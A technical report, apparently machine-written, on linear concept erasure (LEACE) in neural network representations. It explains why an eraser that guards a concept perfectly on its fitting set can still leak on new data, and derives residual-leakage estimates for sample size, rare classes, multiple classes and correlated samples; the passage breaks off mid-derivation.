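# Concept erasure on new data: why an eraser that is perfect on its fitting sample can leak

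## What a linear eraser guarantees, and for which data

Concept erasure methods edit a neural network's internal vectors to remove information about a chosen attribute. A network converts an input, such as a text or an image, into a vector of d numbers, where d is often several hundred. This vector is called the input's representation, and the network's later layers, or a small model trained on top, work from it alone. Representations tend to contain more information than their users need. For example, the vector that a language model computes from a professional biography reflects the person's gender as well as their job, so a model that sorts biographies by profession can use gender to guess the job.

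Some people erase concepts for fairness, to keep a classifier from using gender or race. Interpretability researchers delete a concept from a network's vectors and check whether the network's behaviour changes, which indicates whether it relied on that concept.

The running example here is the standard test bed, a dataset of short biographies that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019, with labels for 28 professions and two genders. Researchers feed each biography to BERT, a language model, and keep one vector of d numbers per biography. They then train a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept (here gender) from the vector. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Such a probe predicts gender well from unedited BERT vectors. An eraser is a fixed map that changes every vector so that the probe fails. Researchers fit it on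 n labelled samples, called the fitting set. After that it needs no labels, so it can edit the vectors of biographies with no recorded gender.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), the eraser that matters most in what follows. It has a closed form, computed from a few averages over the fitting set without iterative training. On the biographies, it brought gender prediction down to chance with a small edit, and a profession classifier kept most of its accuracy (77.3 percent, against 79.3 before). The gap between women and men in how often that classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased vectors. LEACE also comes with a proof that no linear probe can recover the concept, but the proof covers only the data used to fit the eraser.

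### Why equal means are enough

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proposes a definition of "cannot recover" based on prediction loss. Vectors are guarded against a family of classifiers if the best classifier in the family lowers the loss by less than some ε compared with ignoring the vectors. Belrose and colleagues use a stricter version for linear predictors, in which a representation linearly guards a concept Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. A convex loss is a penalty whose graph never bends downward, such as squared error or the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression. For the biographies, the best constant prediction is the overall share of women.

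Linear guardedness is equivalent to every class having the same mean vector, a condition that is much easier to check.

If the average vector of women's biographies equals that of men's, no linear probe with a convex loss can have a lower average loss than the best constant predictor. By Jensen's inequality, the probe's average loss over the women is at least the loss it would have if it gave every woman its average prediction for women. Because the probe is linear, that average prediction is its prediction at the women's mean vector. The same holds for the men. The two mean vectors are equal, so both average predictions are the same number, and the probe does no better than a constant predictor that always outputs that number.

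Now suppose that the means differ. Write Z = 1 for a woman and Z = 0 for a man, let p be the share of women, and start from the best constant predictor, a logistic probe with all its weights at zero. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights, at that starting point, is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - Z)X] = -\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z).$$

If this vector is not zero, moving the weights slightly against the gradient lowers the loss, so the constant is not the best linear predictor. Belrose and colleagues prove this for any number of classes.

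For two classes, the cross-covariance between representation and label, Cov(X, Z), equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the class means, where p is the fraction of examples in one class. It is therefore zero exactly when the class means are equal, and both conditions are equivalent to linear guardedness. They are also equivalent to a condition that matters for fairness. If the two classes are women and men, every linear function of the representation has the same average for both.

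If an eraser multiplies the vector X by a matrix A and adds a constant b, then Cov(AX + b, Z) = A Cov(X, Z). The eraser therefore removes the concept, in the linear sense, if and only if A Cov(X, Z) = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything.

### The LEACE formula, by hand

LEACE is the choice that disturbs the vectors least. Among all maps of the form Ax + b that reduce the cross-covariance to zero, it has the smallest average squared distance between the old vector and the new one:

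$$r(x) = x - S^{1/2}\, P\, S^{+1/2}\,(x - \mu)$$

The symbols are as follows.

- x is the vector to edit, and μ is the mean of all the vectors, both genders together.
- S is the d-by-d covariance matrix of the vectors, which records how each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together.
- S^{1/2} is the symmetric matrix (with no negative eigenvalues) that gives S when multiplied by itself.
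- S^{+1/2} is the inverse of S^{1/2}, or its pseudoinverse if some directions have no variance. Multiplying by it is whitening: it rescales the data so that their covariance becomes the identity matrix.
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened cross-covariance. For two classes this is a single direction u = S^{+1/2} Cov(X, Z), and P = uuᵀ/(uᵀu).

Read from right to left, the formula centres the vector, whitens it, keeps the part along the concept direction, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result from the original vector. For a concept with k classes, P covers at most k − 1 directions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, they removed 17 dimensions.

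They also give a four-point example, recast here in terms of biographies, that is small enough to check by hand. Each vector has two coordinates. The first is +1 for a medical biography and −1 for a legal one, and is unrelated to gender. The second is the first plus the gender label z, which is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man.

| Biography | z | Original vector | After setting coordinate 2 to zero | After LEACE |
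|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, woman | +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Medical, man | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Legal, woman | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Legal, man | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The overall mean is (0, 0). The women average (0, 1) and the men (0, −1), so the means differ in the second coordinate only, and the cross-covariance is (0, 1). The first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. That gives

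$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad S^{1/2} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad S^{+1/2} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The whitened concept direction is u = S^{+1/2}(0, 1) = (−1, 2)/√5, which happens to have length 1.

The medical woman's vector is (1, 2), which whitening turns into (1, 3)/√5. Its component along u is (−1 + 6)/5 = 1, so the part to remove is u itself. Undoing the whitening gives S^{1/2}u = (0, 1), and subtracting this from the original vector gives (1, 2) − (0, 1) = (1, 1). The other three points work the same way, and the eraser replaces (x₁, x₂) with (x₁, x₁).

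Both edits in the table equalise the class means, but the average squared change is 2 for setting the second coordinate to zero and 1 for LEACE. Zeroing changes the data more because the second coordinate held information about profession as well as gender. LEACE rebuilds the profession information from the first coordinate and discards only what the first coordinate cannot explain.

### The distribution that the theorem covers

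The proof above uses expectations throughout (a mean, a covariance and an average loss), so the theorem is exact for whatever distribution they are taken over. If we knew the true mean vectors of women's and men's biographies and the true covariance, LEACE would guard gender across the whole population of biographies, including those not yet written.

Nobody knows these quantities, so in practice people estimate them by averaging over the n labelled vectors they have. These averages are also the exact values for the distribution that puts weight 1/n on each vector in the fitting set and no weight anywhere else. The proof applies to that distribution, so the class means of the erased fitting set agree to within rounding error, and no linear probe beats the constant predictor on the fitting set, wherever the probe's weights came from. A new biography is not part of that distribution, so the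 proof does not cover it. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that guardedness holds on the data used to fit the eraser and does not automatically extend to unseen data.

Suppose the four biographies in the toy example are a sample, and that over all biographies the mean vector of women minus that of men is (0.2, 2.2), a made-up figure, instead of the (0, 2) estimated from the sample. The fitted map still replaces (x₁, x₂) by (x₁, x₁), so it turns the true difference into (0.2, 0.2). Most of the gap is gone, but the average woman and the average man still differ, and a linear probe with enough new training data can use that difference. This residual mean difference would be zero only if the estimated difference pointed in exactly the right direction, which an estimate from finitely many samples practically never does. It grows with the number of dimensions d and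 shrinks with the number of samples n.

Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness for a distribution and, separately, empirical guardedness for a finite dataset. They leave the precise bounds and guarantees of the empirical version to future research. Later claims of a guarantee have not always kept the two apart. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, note that earlier work on erasure often fitted the eraser and trained the probe on the same samples, in which case LEACE is certain to show zero leakage.

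Probing the erased fitting set does little more than catch bugs in the code, and it gives almost no evidence about how well the eraser works on new data. A logistic probe trained to optimality on that set ends up with all weights at zero and outputs the same score for every biography, however badly the eraser would work on the next thousand.

### Three reasons why a probe may still succeed

When a probe recovers gender from erased biographies, the cause may be an imperfect estimate of the class means. There are two other possible causes, and they need different remedies.

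A linear eraser can leave nonlinear information about a concept in the data. Suppose that women's vectors cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's around (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with all four clusters equally common. Both classes average (0, 0), so gender is linearly guarded and LEACE has nothing to remove. But the quadrant a vector falls in still reveals the gender. Ravfogel and colleagues use an arrangement of four clusters to show that a classifier with four output labels can identify the quadrant, and that a simple second classifier can then predict the erased concept from the first one's output.

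The researchers also tested this on the BERT biographies, using an eraser trained adversarially. Linear models predicted gender from the erased vectors with an accuracy no more than 2 percent above the share of the larger class. A classifier with four to eight output labels, trained specifically to reveal gender through its choice of label, recovered it almost completely. The erased vectors therefore still contained the information, but this result does not show that an ordinary profession classifier would expose it. In the two-label version, classifiers trained only to predict profession revealed much less about gender than those trained to reveal it.

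More fitting data cannot fix this, because the quadrant pattern already satisfies the theorem's conditions exactly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) is one of the papers that build erasers for this kind of signal. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, in general, nobody can defeat every nonlinear adversary without severely damaging the vectors, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

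The remaining cause of leakage is a change in the data's distribution. An eraser fitted on biographies of academics can leak on biographies of athletes if the athletes' class means differ in another direction, even if the academics' means are known exactly. Editing the vectors at one layer of a language model also shifts the distribution of vectors at all later layers, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited model may fail when used together. Belrose and colleagues avoid this by fitting the erasers in layer order, each on vectors that the earlier erasers have already changed.

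In principle, an audit can distinguish the three causes of leakage. Leakage from estimation error shrinks as the fitting set grows, provided the added samples come from the same source as the test data. Purely nonlinear leakage can be detected only with a probe more flexible than a linear one. Distribution shift leaves a linear signal that a larger fitting set from the old source does not remove. In real audits, these causes often occur together. The rest of this report focuses on estimation error because it arises even when the probe is linear and the new data come from the same distribution as the fitting set.

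### What counts as chance

To say that a probe succeeds one needs a floor to compare it with, and the floor depends on the measure.

The floor for accuracy is the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. Naowarat and colleagues measure leakage by reporting a probe's accuracy on the erased vectors, with the majority-class accuracy as the best possible result for the eraser and the accuracy on the unedited vectors as the worst. The baseline can be very high. Of the 19,237 chest radiographs that He and colleagues use, 1,423 show a chest tube, so always answering "no tube" is right 92.6 percent of the time. A probe can extract a good deal of information about tubes without exceeding that accuracy.

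The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids this difficulty. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example (a woman's biography, say) higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A score unrelated to the label has an expected AUROC of 0.5, however rare the positive class is, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

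The theorem's guarantee, linear guardedness, limits convex loss, which neither measure quite captures. A classifier with high loss can still be accurate. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a classifier on balanced classes that always assigns probability ½ + Δ to the right answer. When Δ is tiny, its loss is nearly that of a coin flip, yet it is right every time. They therefore define guardedness separately in terms of accuracy.

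In that example the loss still improves a little. The gap persists even when the class means are exactly equal and the loss cannot improve at all. Suppose a linear score is 0 for every man, +1 for nine women in ten and −9 for the tenth, so that both classes average 0. A random woman outscores a random man nine times in ten, so the AUROC is 0.9, and with equally many women and men a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 95 percent of them correctly. Logistic regression would not use this score, because the penalty for the tenth woman cancels any gain on the other nine. In a second example, the score is normally distributed around 0 for both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 for women and 2 for men. The AUROC is then exactly 0.5, but a cut-off at about 1.36, with lower scores classified as women, is right 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

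An AUROC of 0.53 on new biographies suggests a residual difference between the class means but doesn't prove one. As He and colleagues also point out, a linear score can be informative even when the group means are equal. Comparing the two class means directly, on biographies not used to fit the eraser, is a more specific test.

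## How error in the estimated class means leaves a signal on new data

Fitting a linear eraser for a two-class concept amounts to estimating one vector, the difference between the class means. In the running example, the true difference δ is the mean vector of all women's biographies minus that of all men's. The same difference computed on the fitting set is δ̂ = δ + ξ, where ξ is sampling noise.

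Let the eraser be the map that sends x to Mx + b, where M is a d-by-d matrix. The constant b moves both classes by the same amount, so it has no effect on the difference between them. Because the eraser equalises the class means of the fitting set, Mδ̂ = 0. Applying M to the true difference gives

$$M\delta = M(\hat\delta - \xi) = -M\xi.$$

The left side is the residual mean difference, and the right side contains only the noise and the eraser. The identity holds for any linear eraser that equalises the class means of its fitting set, however many vectors there are and however they are distributed.

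We can check this on the four-biography example. The true difference was (0.2, 2.2) and the fitted one was (0, 2), so ξ = (−0.2, −0.2). The eraser replaces (x₁, x₂) with (x₁, x₁), which leaves ξ unchanged, so −Mξ = (0.2, 0.2), the residual found earlier.

The fitting set shows no class signal after erasure because the difference between its class means is δ + ξ, and Mδ and Mξ cancel. New biographies have the same δ but different noise, so nothing cancels Mδ.

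### How long the residual is

The size of the residual depends on how ξ is distributed, and the calculation is easiest in coordinates where the covariance within each class is the identity. In these coordinates, every direction has a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and orthogonal directions are uncorrelated. LEACE is the same map whichever coordinates are used to compute it, because it makes the smallest edit under every norm that comes from an inner product.

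In these coordinates M is an orthogonal projection: it deletes the direction of δ̂ and leaves the other d − 1 directions alone. (LEACE whitens with the covariance of both classes pooled, which includes the gap between them. That gap only stretches the space along δ̂, so the deleted direction stays the same.)

So far the within-class covariance has been treated as known. In practice people estimate it too, which adds a second error, discussed in the next section. The two errors can be studied separately because, for two Gaussian classes with a common covariance, the difference of the sample means is statistically independent of the estimated within-class scatter (*Focused median bias reduction*, 2026). The distribution of ξ is therefore the same whether the covariance estimate is good or bad.

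Let p be the share of positive examples (women, say) among the n samples. The women's sample mean averages np vectors, so each of its coordinates has variance 1/(np). Each coordinate of the men's mean has variance 1/(n(1 − p)). The variances add, and each coordinate of ξ has variance

$$t = \frac{1}{np} + \frac{1}{n(1-p)} = \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

He and colleagues work out what follows when δ is long compared with ξ. The fitted difference then points almost exactly along δ, so the eraser deletes nearly the same direction whatever the noise was. The other d − 1 coordinates of ξ survive, each with a mean square of t, and the squared length of the residual is about

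$$\|M\delta\|^2 \approx \frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

With d = 768, the dimension of the vectors in their experiments, and 10,000 samples split evenly between the classes, t = 0.0004. Each coordinate of the estimated difference is then off by about 0.02 standard deviations. That error is hard to notice in a single coordinate, but 767 such errors add up to a squared length of 0.31, or a length of 0.55. After erasure, the two classes still lie more than half a standard deviation apart along one direction.

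The strength of the concept does not appear in the formula, even though a stronger concept is easier to locate. If δ doubles in length, the angle between δ̂ and δ roughly halves, so the eraser misses about half as large a fraction of a vector twice as long, and the leftover stays about the same.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis*, prove a bound on the angle. Principal component analysis compresses vectors to the few directions along which they vary most, and the fair version requires the compressed vectors to hide a group attribute. Their algorithm estimates the mean difference between the groups and some directions in which the groups' second moments differ, then excludes all of them. They derive how many independent samples are enough to bring the error in the excluded directions below a tolerance ε. The part of this sample count due to the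 mean difference grows as 1/ε², as one over the share of the smaller group, and as one over the squared length of the mean difference (strictly, of the part outside the other excluded directions).

The formula above has the same form. If D is the length of δ, the sine of the angle between δ̂ and δ is about √((d − 1)t)/D, and keeping it below ε takes about (d − 1)/(p(1 − p)D²ε²) samples. So estimating the direction accurately takes more data when the concept is weak (small D), even though the leftover signal does not depend on D. The theorem omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it confirms the scaling but can't be used to calculate how many biographies to collect.

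### From a distance to an AUROC

A residual length becomes a leakage figure once the classes have a known shape. Suppose that both are Gaussian, and that a probe scores each vector by its position along the residual. Women's and men's scores then follow two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, whose means lie r apart, where r is the length of the residual. The score of a random woman minus that of a random man has mean r and variance 2, so it is positive with probability Φ(r/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Inserting the residual gives the reference value of He and colleagues:

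$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2\,n\,p(1-p)}}\right).$$

With 768 dimensions and 10,000 balanced samples, this is 0.65. For balanced classes and large n, the excess over 0.5 is close to √((d − 1)/(πn)), so halving it takes four times as many samples. Reaching 0.55 takes nearly 100,000 samples, and reaching 0.51 takes about 2.4 million.

The number depends on three assumptions. The n samples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new data. The concept is strong, meaning that δ is much longer than ξ. Both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, although the length formula doesn't require them to be Gaussian.

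He and colleagues call the derivation an order-of-magnitude argument and use the AUROC only as a rough upper reference, because the formula assumes the attacker already knows the direction of the residual, as it would with unlimited training data. A real attacker has to estimate that direction from its own labelled examples, and any error in the estimate lowers its AUROC.

A simulation in the same paper shows that the residual grows as the number of samples per dimension falls. The researchers had a formula for how much LEACE harms a linear classifier whose task is associated with the erased concept. The formula assumes that the class means are exactly equal on new data. In 27 settings using simulated Gaussian vectors with 64 dimensions and 40,000 samples, the predicted loss was off by 0.003 AUROC on average. With only about 31 samples per dimension, the formula overestimated the harm by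 0.017 to 0.029 because the eraser had not fully equalised the means on the new sample. Adding the measured residual to the formula reduced the error to between 0.001 and 0.003.

### Faint concepts

The strong-signal formula can give impossible results. With 768 dimensions and 1,000 balanced samples, it gives a squared residual of 3.07. If the classes started one standard deviation apart, this would mean that erasure had moved them further apart, but an orthogonal projection cannot lengthen a vector.

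The fix below is a calculation from the definitions and does not appear in the paper by He and colleagues. It keeps their assumptions except the strong signal. Split ξ into its component along δ, which has variance t, and the remainder at right angles to δ, which has d − 1 coordinates and a mean squared length of (d − 1)t. The squared length of the fitted difference then averages D² + dt. The eraser deletes the direction of δ̂, so what it misses of δ has squared length D² sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The squared sine is the squared length of the right-angled part divided by that of the whole fitted difference. Replacing both by their averages gives

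$$\|M\delta\|^2 \approx \frac{D^2\,(d-1)\,t}{D^2 + d\,t}.$$

Using averages is safe when d is large. With 768 dimensions, the squared length of the right-angled part varies by only about 5 percent from one fitting set to the next. The squared signal that survives erasure never exceeds D². For a strong concept, it approaches (d − 1)t. For a very faint one, it approaches D², because δ̂ is then mostly noise and the eraser deletes an almost random direction. Half of the squared signal survives when D² = dt. With 768 dimensions and balanced classes, this happens at 768 samples if D = 2 and at 3,072 if D = 1.

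The table gives the AUROC of a probe that is given the residual direction, first under the strong-signal formula and then for two finite signal strengths. Without erasure, such a probe would reach 0.92 at D = 2 and 0.76 at D = 1.

| Dimensions d | Samples n | Share of positives p | Squared residual, strong signal | AUROC, strong signal | AUROC, D = 2 | AUROC, D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
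| 768 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.07 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 768 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 768 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 768 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

With 1,000 samples and D = 1, erasure only lowers the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.73, even though a probe trained to optimality on the fitting set scores exactly 0.5. By 100,000 samples, the strength of the concept hardly matters, and the three AUROC columns match.

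The weak-signal formula needs a value for D, and the fitting set gives a misleading one. The squared length of δ̂ averages D² + dt, which is larger than D². In the first row with D = 1, it averages about 4.07, as if D were about 2. Neuroscientists meet the same problem when they measure the distance between two patterns of brain activity. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) explains that the noise is squared along with the difference, so it does not average out. The remedy it gives is to estimate the difference twice, from separate parts of the data, and take the inner product of the two estimates. Their noise is independent, so the expected value of the product is the true squared distance. This unbiased estimate can be negative when the true distance is near zero.

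### Rare classes

The factor 1/(p(1 − p)) is 4 for balanced classes, 21 when 5 percent of examples are positive, and 101 when 1 percent are. It comes from the sum 1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)), where the smaller class contributes most of the total. With 5 percent positives, 10,000 samples leave as large a residual as 1,900 balanced ones.

The 5 percent row of the table uses 500 positives and 9,500 negatives. Collecting 10,000 more negatives would lower the squared residual from 1.61 to 1.57, while collecting 500 more positives would lower it to 0.85. When the concept is rare, the number of positives is therefore a better guide than the sample count that people usually quote for an eraser. The bound of Lee and colleagues has a similar dependence, since the sufficient number of samples goes to infinity as the smaller group's share goes to zero.

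The formula assumes that both classes have the same covariance. If the rare class varies more than the common one, its estimated mean is even noisier, and the factor understates the effect.

He and colleagues ran into this with their chest radiographs. Besides ordinary LEACE, they fitted a variant that equalises the means of images with and without a chest tube separately for patients who have a collapsed lung and patients who do not. Each group needs its own estimate of the mean difference, so the n and p in the formula are those of the group. Only 170 of the 19,237 images show a tube and no collapsed lung, and about 100 of these fall in each fitting set. With roughly 9,100 negatives, the strong-signal formula gives a squared residual of 7.8 and a reference AUROC of 0.98. A logistic-regression attacker, which had only about 25 such positives to learn from, reached 0.65. The reference correctly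 identifies the patients without a collapsed lung as the group where the eraser is least reliable, but it is of no use for predicting the attacker's AUROC.

### More than two classes

A concept with k classes, such as the 28 professions in the biography data, has many differences between class means. A natural way to combine them into a single number is the between-class variance, which is the average squared distance of a class mean from the overall mean, with each class weighted by its share of the samples. For two classes, it equals p(1 − p) times the squared mean difference. The residual for k classes follows from the definitions under the same assumptions as before, again in coordinates where the within-class covariance is the identity.

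If class j has share p_j, each coordinate of its sample mean has variance 1/(np_j). Weighting this variance by p_j gives 1/n for every class, because a rare class has a noisier mean but a proportionally smaller weight. The class means must average to the overall mean, which removes one degree of freedom and leaves k − 1 independent noise vectors, each with variance 1/n in every coordinate.

The eraser deletes the space that the fitted class means span around their overall mean, which has k − 1 dimensions. The matrix identity from the two-class case carries over unchanged, with a matrix of class means in place of δ. The noise therefore survives in the other d − k + 1 dimensions, and when every direction in which the class means differ is strong, the residual between-class variance is about

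$$\frac{(k-1)(d-k+1)}{n}.$$

With k = 2 this is (d − 1)/n, the two-class result multiplied by p(1 − p).

With 768 dimensions and 10,000 biographies, the residual between-class variance is 0.077 for gender and 2.0 for 28 professions. The eraser has to estimate 27 directions for professions but only one for gender, from the same data. If the professions were equally common, it would estimate each class mean from about 357 biographies. The squared residual between any two professions would then be 2k(d − k + 1)/n, and a probe given the direction of this residual would separate them with an AUROC of about 0.93, compared with 0.65 for gender.

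These figures assume a strong signal, which similar professions may not have. The eraser is still an orthogonal projection, so the residual cannot exceed the vectors' between-class variance before erasure. If two professions have nearly the same mean vector, their means stay close after erasure.

The AUROC between two classes does not depend on how common they are, so unlike the between-class variance, it reflects the full noise in a rare class's mean.

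### Samples that are not independent

Every formula so far assumes that the n samples are independent. This is nearly true of biographies of different people, but often not of vectors from language and speech models, because one text supplies hundreds of tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model processes) and one recording supplies thousands of short frames. Vectors from the same source share features, such as a topic or a voice, and averaging more vectors from that source does not remove those features.

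The effect is easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose that the data consist of groups, each with c vectors of the same class. Inside a class, let a fraction ρ of the variance in each coordinate come from a component that all members of a group share, and let the rest be independent from vector to vector. The variance of a class mean over n₁ vectors is then

$$\frac{1}{n_1}\bigl(1 + (c-1)\rho\bigr).$$

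The error is as large as it would be with n/(1 + (c − 1)ρ) independent samples, so this is the effective sample size to use in the formulas above. It cannot exceed the number of groups divided by ρ, however large c is.

In their speech experiments, for example, Naowarat and colleagues fitted their erasers on five hours of recordings from 40 speakers, using the vectors that the speech model HuBERT computes for each frame. HuBERT produces 50 frames a second, so five hours yield about 900,000 frames, or 22,500 per speaker. Suppose we use these frames to erase the speaker's gender, and half the speakers are women. The simple model applies because each speaker's frames all have the same label.

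If one percent of the variance is common to all frames of a speaker (an assumed figure), the effective sample size is about 4,000. That gives a reference AUROC of 0.73 for 768-dimensional vectors, whereas the raw frame count would give 0.52. Recording 40 more people for a few minutes each would nearly double the effective size, but another hundred hours of the same 40 people would not raise it above 4,000.

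The effect of correlation within a group depends on how the labels are distributed there. When each group contains all the classes in similar proportions, the shared component shifts every class mean by about the same amount and cancels in the differences. Speech sounds grouped by speaker are an example, since every speaker utters nearly all of them. Neighbouring frames are still correlated, however. A vowel that lasts ten frames yields ten nearly identical vectors, so the effective sample size for that vowel's mean is closer to the number of times it was spoken than to the number of frames.

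Parts of speech in running text behave similarly. Belrose and colleagues fitted the part-of-speech erasers in *LEACE* on 2²² tokens, about 4.2 million. With 18 tags and the 4,096-dimensional vectors of the LLaMA 7B language model, that many tokens gives a residual between-class variance of only 0.017. A text's topic shifts its nouns and verbs alike, so that shift cancels in the difference between their means. But an article about one football player repeats the same few names, which shifts the noun mean but not the verb mean. If such repetition reduced the effective sample size to a hundredth of the token count, the residual would be 1.7.

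ρ differs from one direction to another. The squared residual adds up errors over all directions, so what matters is the average of ρ over directions, which is rarely known in advance. Resampling gives an estimate of t without it. One draws whole speakers or whole texts with replacement from the fitting set, recomputes the difference between the class means each time, and uses the variance of that difference in each coordinate as the estimate of t. Drawing single frames or tokens would break up the groups and again wrongly treat every vector as independent.

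## What the estimated covariance changes when dimensions are many and samples few

LEACE needs two estimates from the fitting set, the difference between the class means and the covariance matrix S. The calculations so far treated the covariance as known. Error in S adds no leakage for a linear probe trained without a penalty on its weights, even though, with 768 dimensions, S has 295,296 distinct entries and the mean difference has only 768. The error does make the edits larger than necessary, and when samples are scarce, it makes the eraser act differently on its fitting points than on new ones.

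### Where the points move, and how far

For two classes, the LEACE formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - s(x)\,\hat\delta, \qquad s(x) = \frac{\hat\delta^{T} S^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\hat\delta^{T} S^{-1}\hat\delta}.$$

The eraser moves each vector x parallel to δ̂, the estimated mean difference, and the vector's score s(x), a single number, determines how far. The covariance affects only the score. On the fitting set, the women's average score is exactly 1 higher than the men's, so the shifts close the gap between the two means.

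The package that accompanies *LEACE* uses this structure. According to its README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, fitting takes memory proportional to d², but the finished eraser needs only memory proportional to d times the number of classes. For a two-class concept, the eraser stores little more than the vector δ̂ and the weights of the score.

Other scores delete the same direction. In the four-biography example, δ̂ is (0, 2). Setting the second coordinate to zero uses the score x₂/2, while LEACE uses (x₂ − x₁)/2. Both edits move points vertically and merge the medical woman at (1, 2) with the medical man at (1, 0), but zeroing the coordinate puts the merged point at (1, 0) and LEACE puts it at (1, 1).

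The theorem in *LEACE* restricts only which directions an eraser maps to zero, so we can choose where the points land. An older eraser, Mean Projection, moves each point along δ̂, which is equivalent to replacing S with the identity matrix.

### Why an unpenalised linear probe is unaffected

Take any score of the form s(x) = wᵀ(x − μ) with wᵀδ̂ = 1, and a linear probe with weights v. Up to a constant, the probe's output on the erased vector is

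$$v^{T}r(x) = v^{T}x - (v^{T}\hat\delta)\,w^{T}x.$$

The probe's output is a linear function of x with weights v − (vᵀδ̂)w, which are at right angles to δ̂ because wᵀδ̂ = 1. If v is already at right angles to δ̂, these weights are just v, whatever w is. A linear probe on erased vectors can therefore compute exactly those linear functions of the original vector whose weights are at right angles to δ̂.

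This set of functions depends only on δ̂, so two erasers that delete the same direction allow the same lowest loss on any probe-training set. If only one probe achieves that loss, it gives the same prediction for every new biography under both erasers. The same argument holds for more than two classes, with δ̂ replaced by the space spanned by the differences between class means.

The earlier residual formula and its AUROC therefore hold for LEACE even when S is a poor estimate. An eraser that used the true covariance and the estimated δ̂ would leak just as much to this kind of probe.

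The result depends on the probe's training not favoring some weights over others. Most practical probes are trained in a way that does, usually with a penalty on the sum of squared weights. In the four-biography example, a probe can recover the profession after zeroing with the weights (1, 0), whose squares add up to 1. After LEACE, both coordinates hold x₁, so the weights (½, ½) give the same output. Their squares add up to ½, so the penalty is smaller.

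Leakage changes in the same way. The made-up true difference of (0.2, 2.2) becomes (0.2, 0) after zeroing and (0.2, 0.2) after LEACE, so a penalised probe can use the leftover gender signal slightly more easily after LEACE. In other data, the leftover signal could be easier to use after zeroing.

Probes trained on fewer samples than dimensions also depend on the coordinates. Many weight vectors fit the probe's training set perfectly, and which one training reaches depends on how the eraser scaled the data vectors.

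### What ignoring the covariance costs

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which deletes the space spanned by the cross-covariance but ignores correlations between coordinates. They erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models and measured how well the models still predicted text.

LLaMA 7B's loss, in bits per byte of text, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. A predictor that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.90, so SAL made the model worse than one that ignores context. LEACE did too in some cases, such as Pythia 12B, where its loss was 3.20, against 2.66 for the token-frequency predictor and 4.69 for SAL.

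The two erasers differ in how much they damage information other than the concept. Differences in linear leakage cannot explain these results, because both erasers delete the same directions when given the same vectors, and the fitting set held about 1,000 tokens for each of LLaMA 7B's 4,096 dimensions. The comparison does not fully isolate this damage, because SAL also lacks the constant term that preserves the overall mean, and each eraser changes the vectors on which later layers' erasers are fitted.

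### More samples than dimensions

The score is closely related to a prediction of the label. Suppose we regress the label Z (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) on the vectors of the fitting set by least squares. Let ẑ(x) be the prediction and R² the share of the label's variance that it explains. Inserting Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)δ̂ into the regression formula gives

$$s(x) = \frac{\hat z(x) - p}{R^2}.$$

The more strongly the regression predicts that a biography describes a woman, the further LEACE moves it along −δ̂.

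This regression can overfit, like any regression with many inputs. The prediction for a fitting point is a weighted sum of all n labels, including the point's own. In least squares, the weight on the point's own label averages (d + 1)/n, which is about one half with two samples per dimension. With 100 samples per dimension, it falls to about 1 percent, and the eraser treats fitting points almost like new ones.

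The same overfitting changes how widely the scores spread. The following calculation from the definitions assumes Gaussian classes with a common covariance and uses coordinates in which that covariance is the identity. S_w is the estimated covariance within the classes. Using it in place of S gives the same score, since the two matrices differ only by a multiple of δ̂δ̂ᵀ. Within each class, the variance of the score is

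$$\frac{1}{\hat\delta^{T}S_w^{-1}\hat\delta}\ \text{ on fitting points,} \qquad \frac{\hat\delta^{T}S_w^{-2}\hat\delta}{(\hat\delta^{T}S_w^{-1}\hat\delta)^2}\ \text{ on new points.}$$
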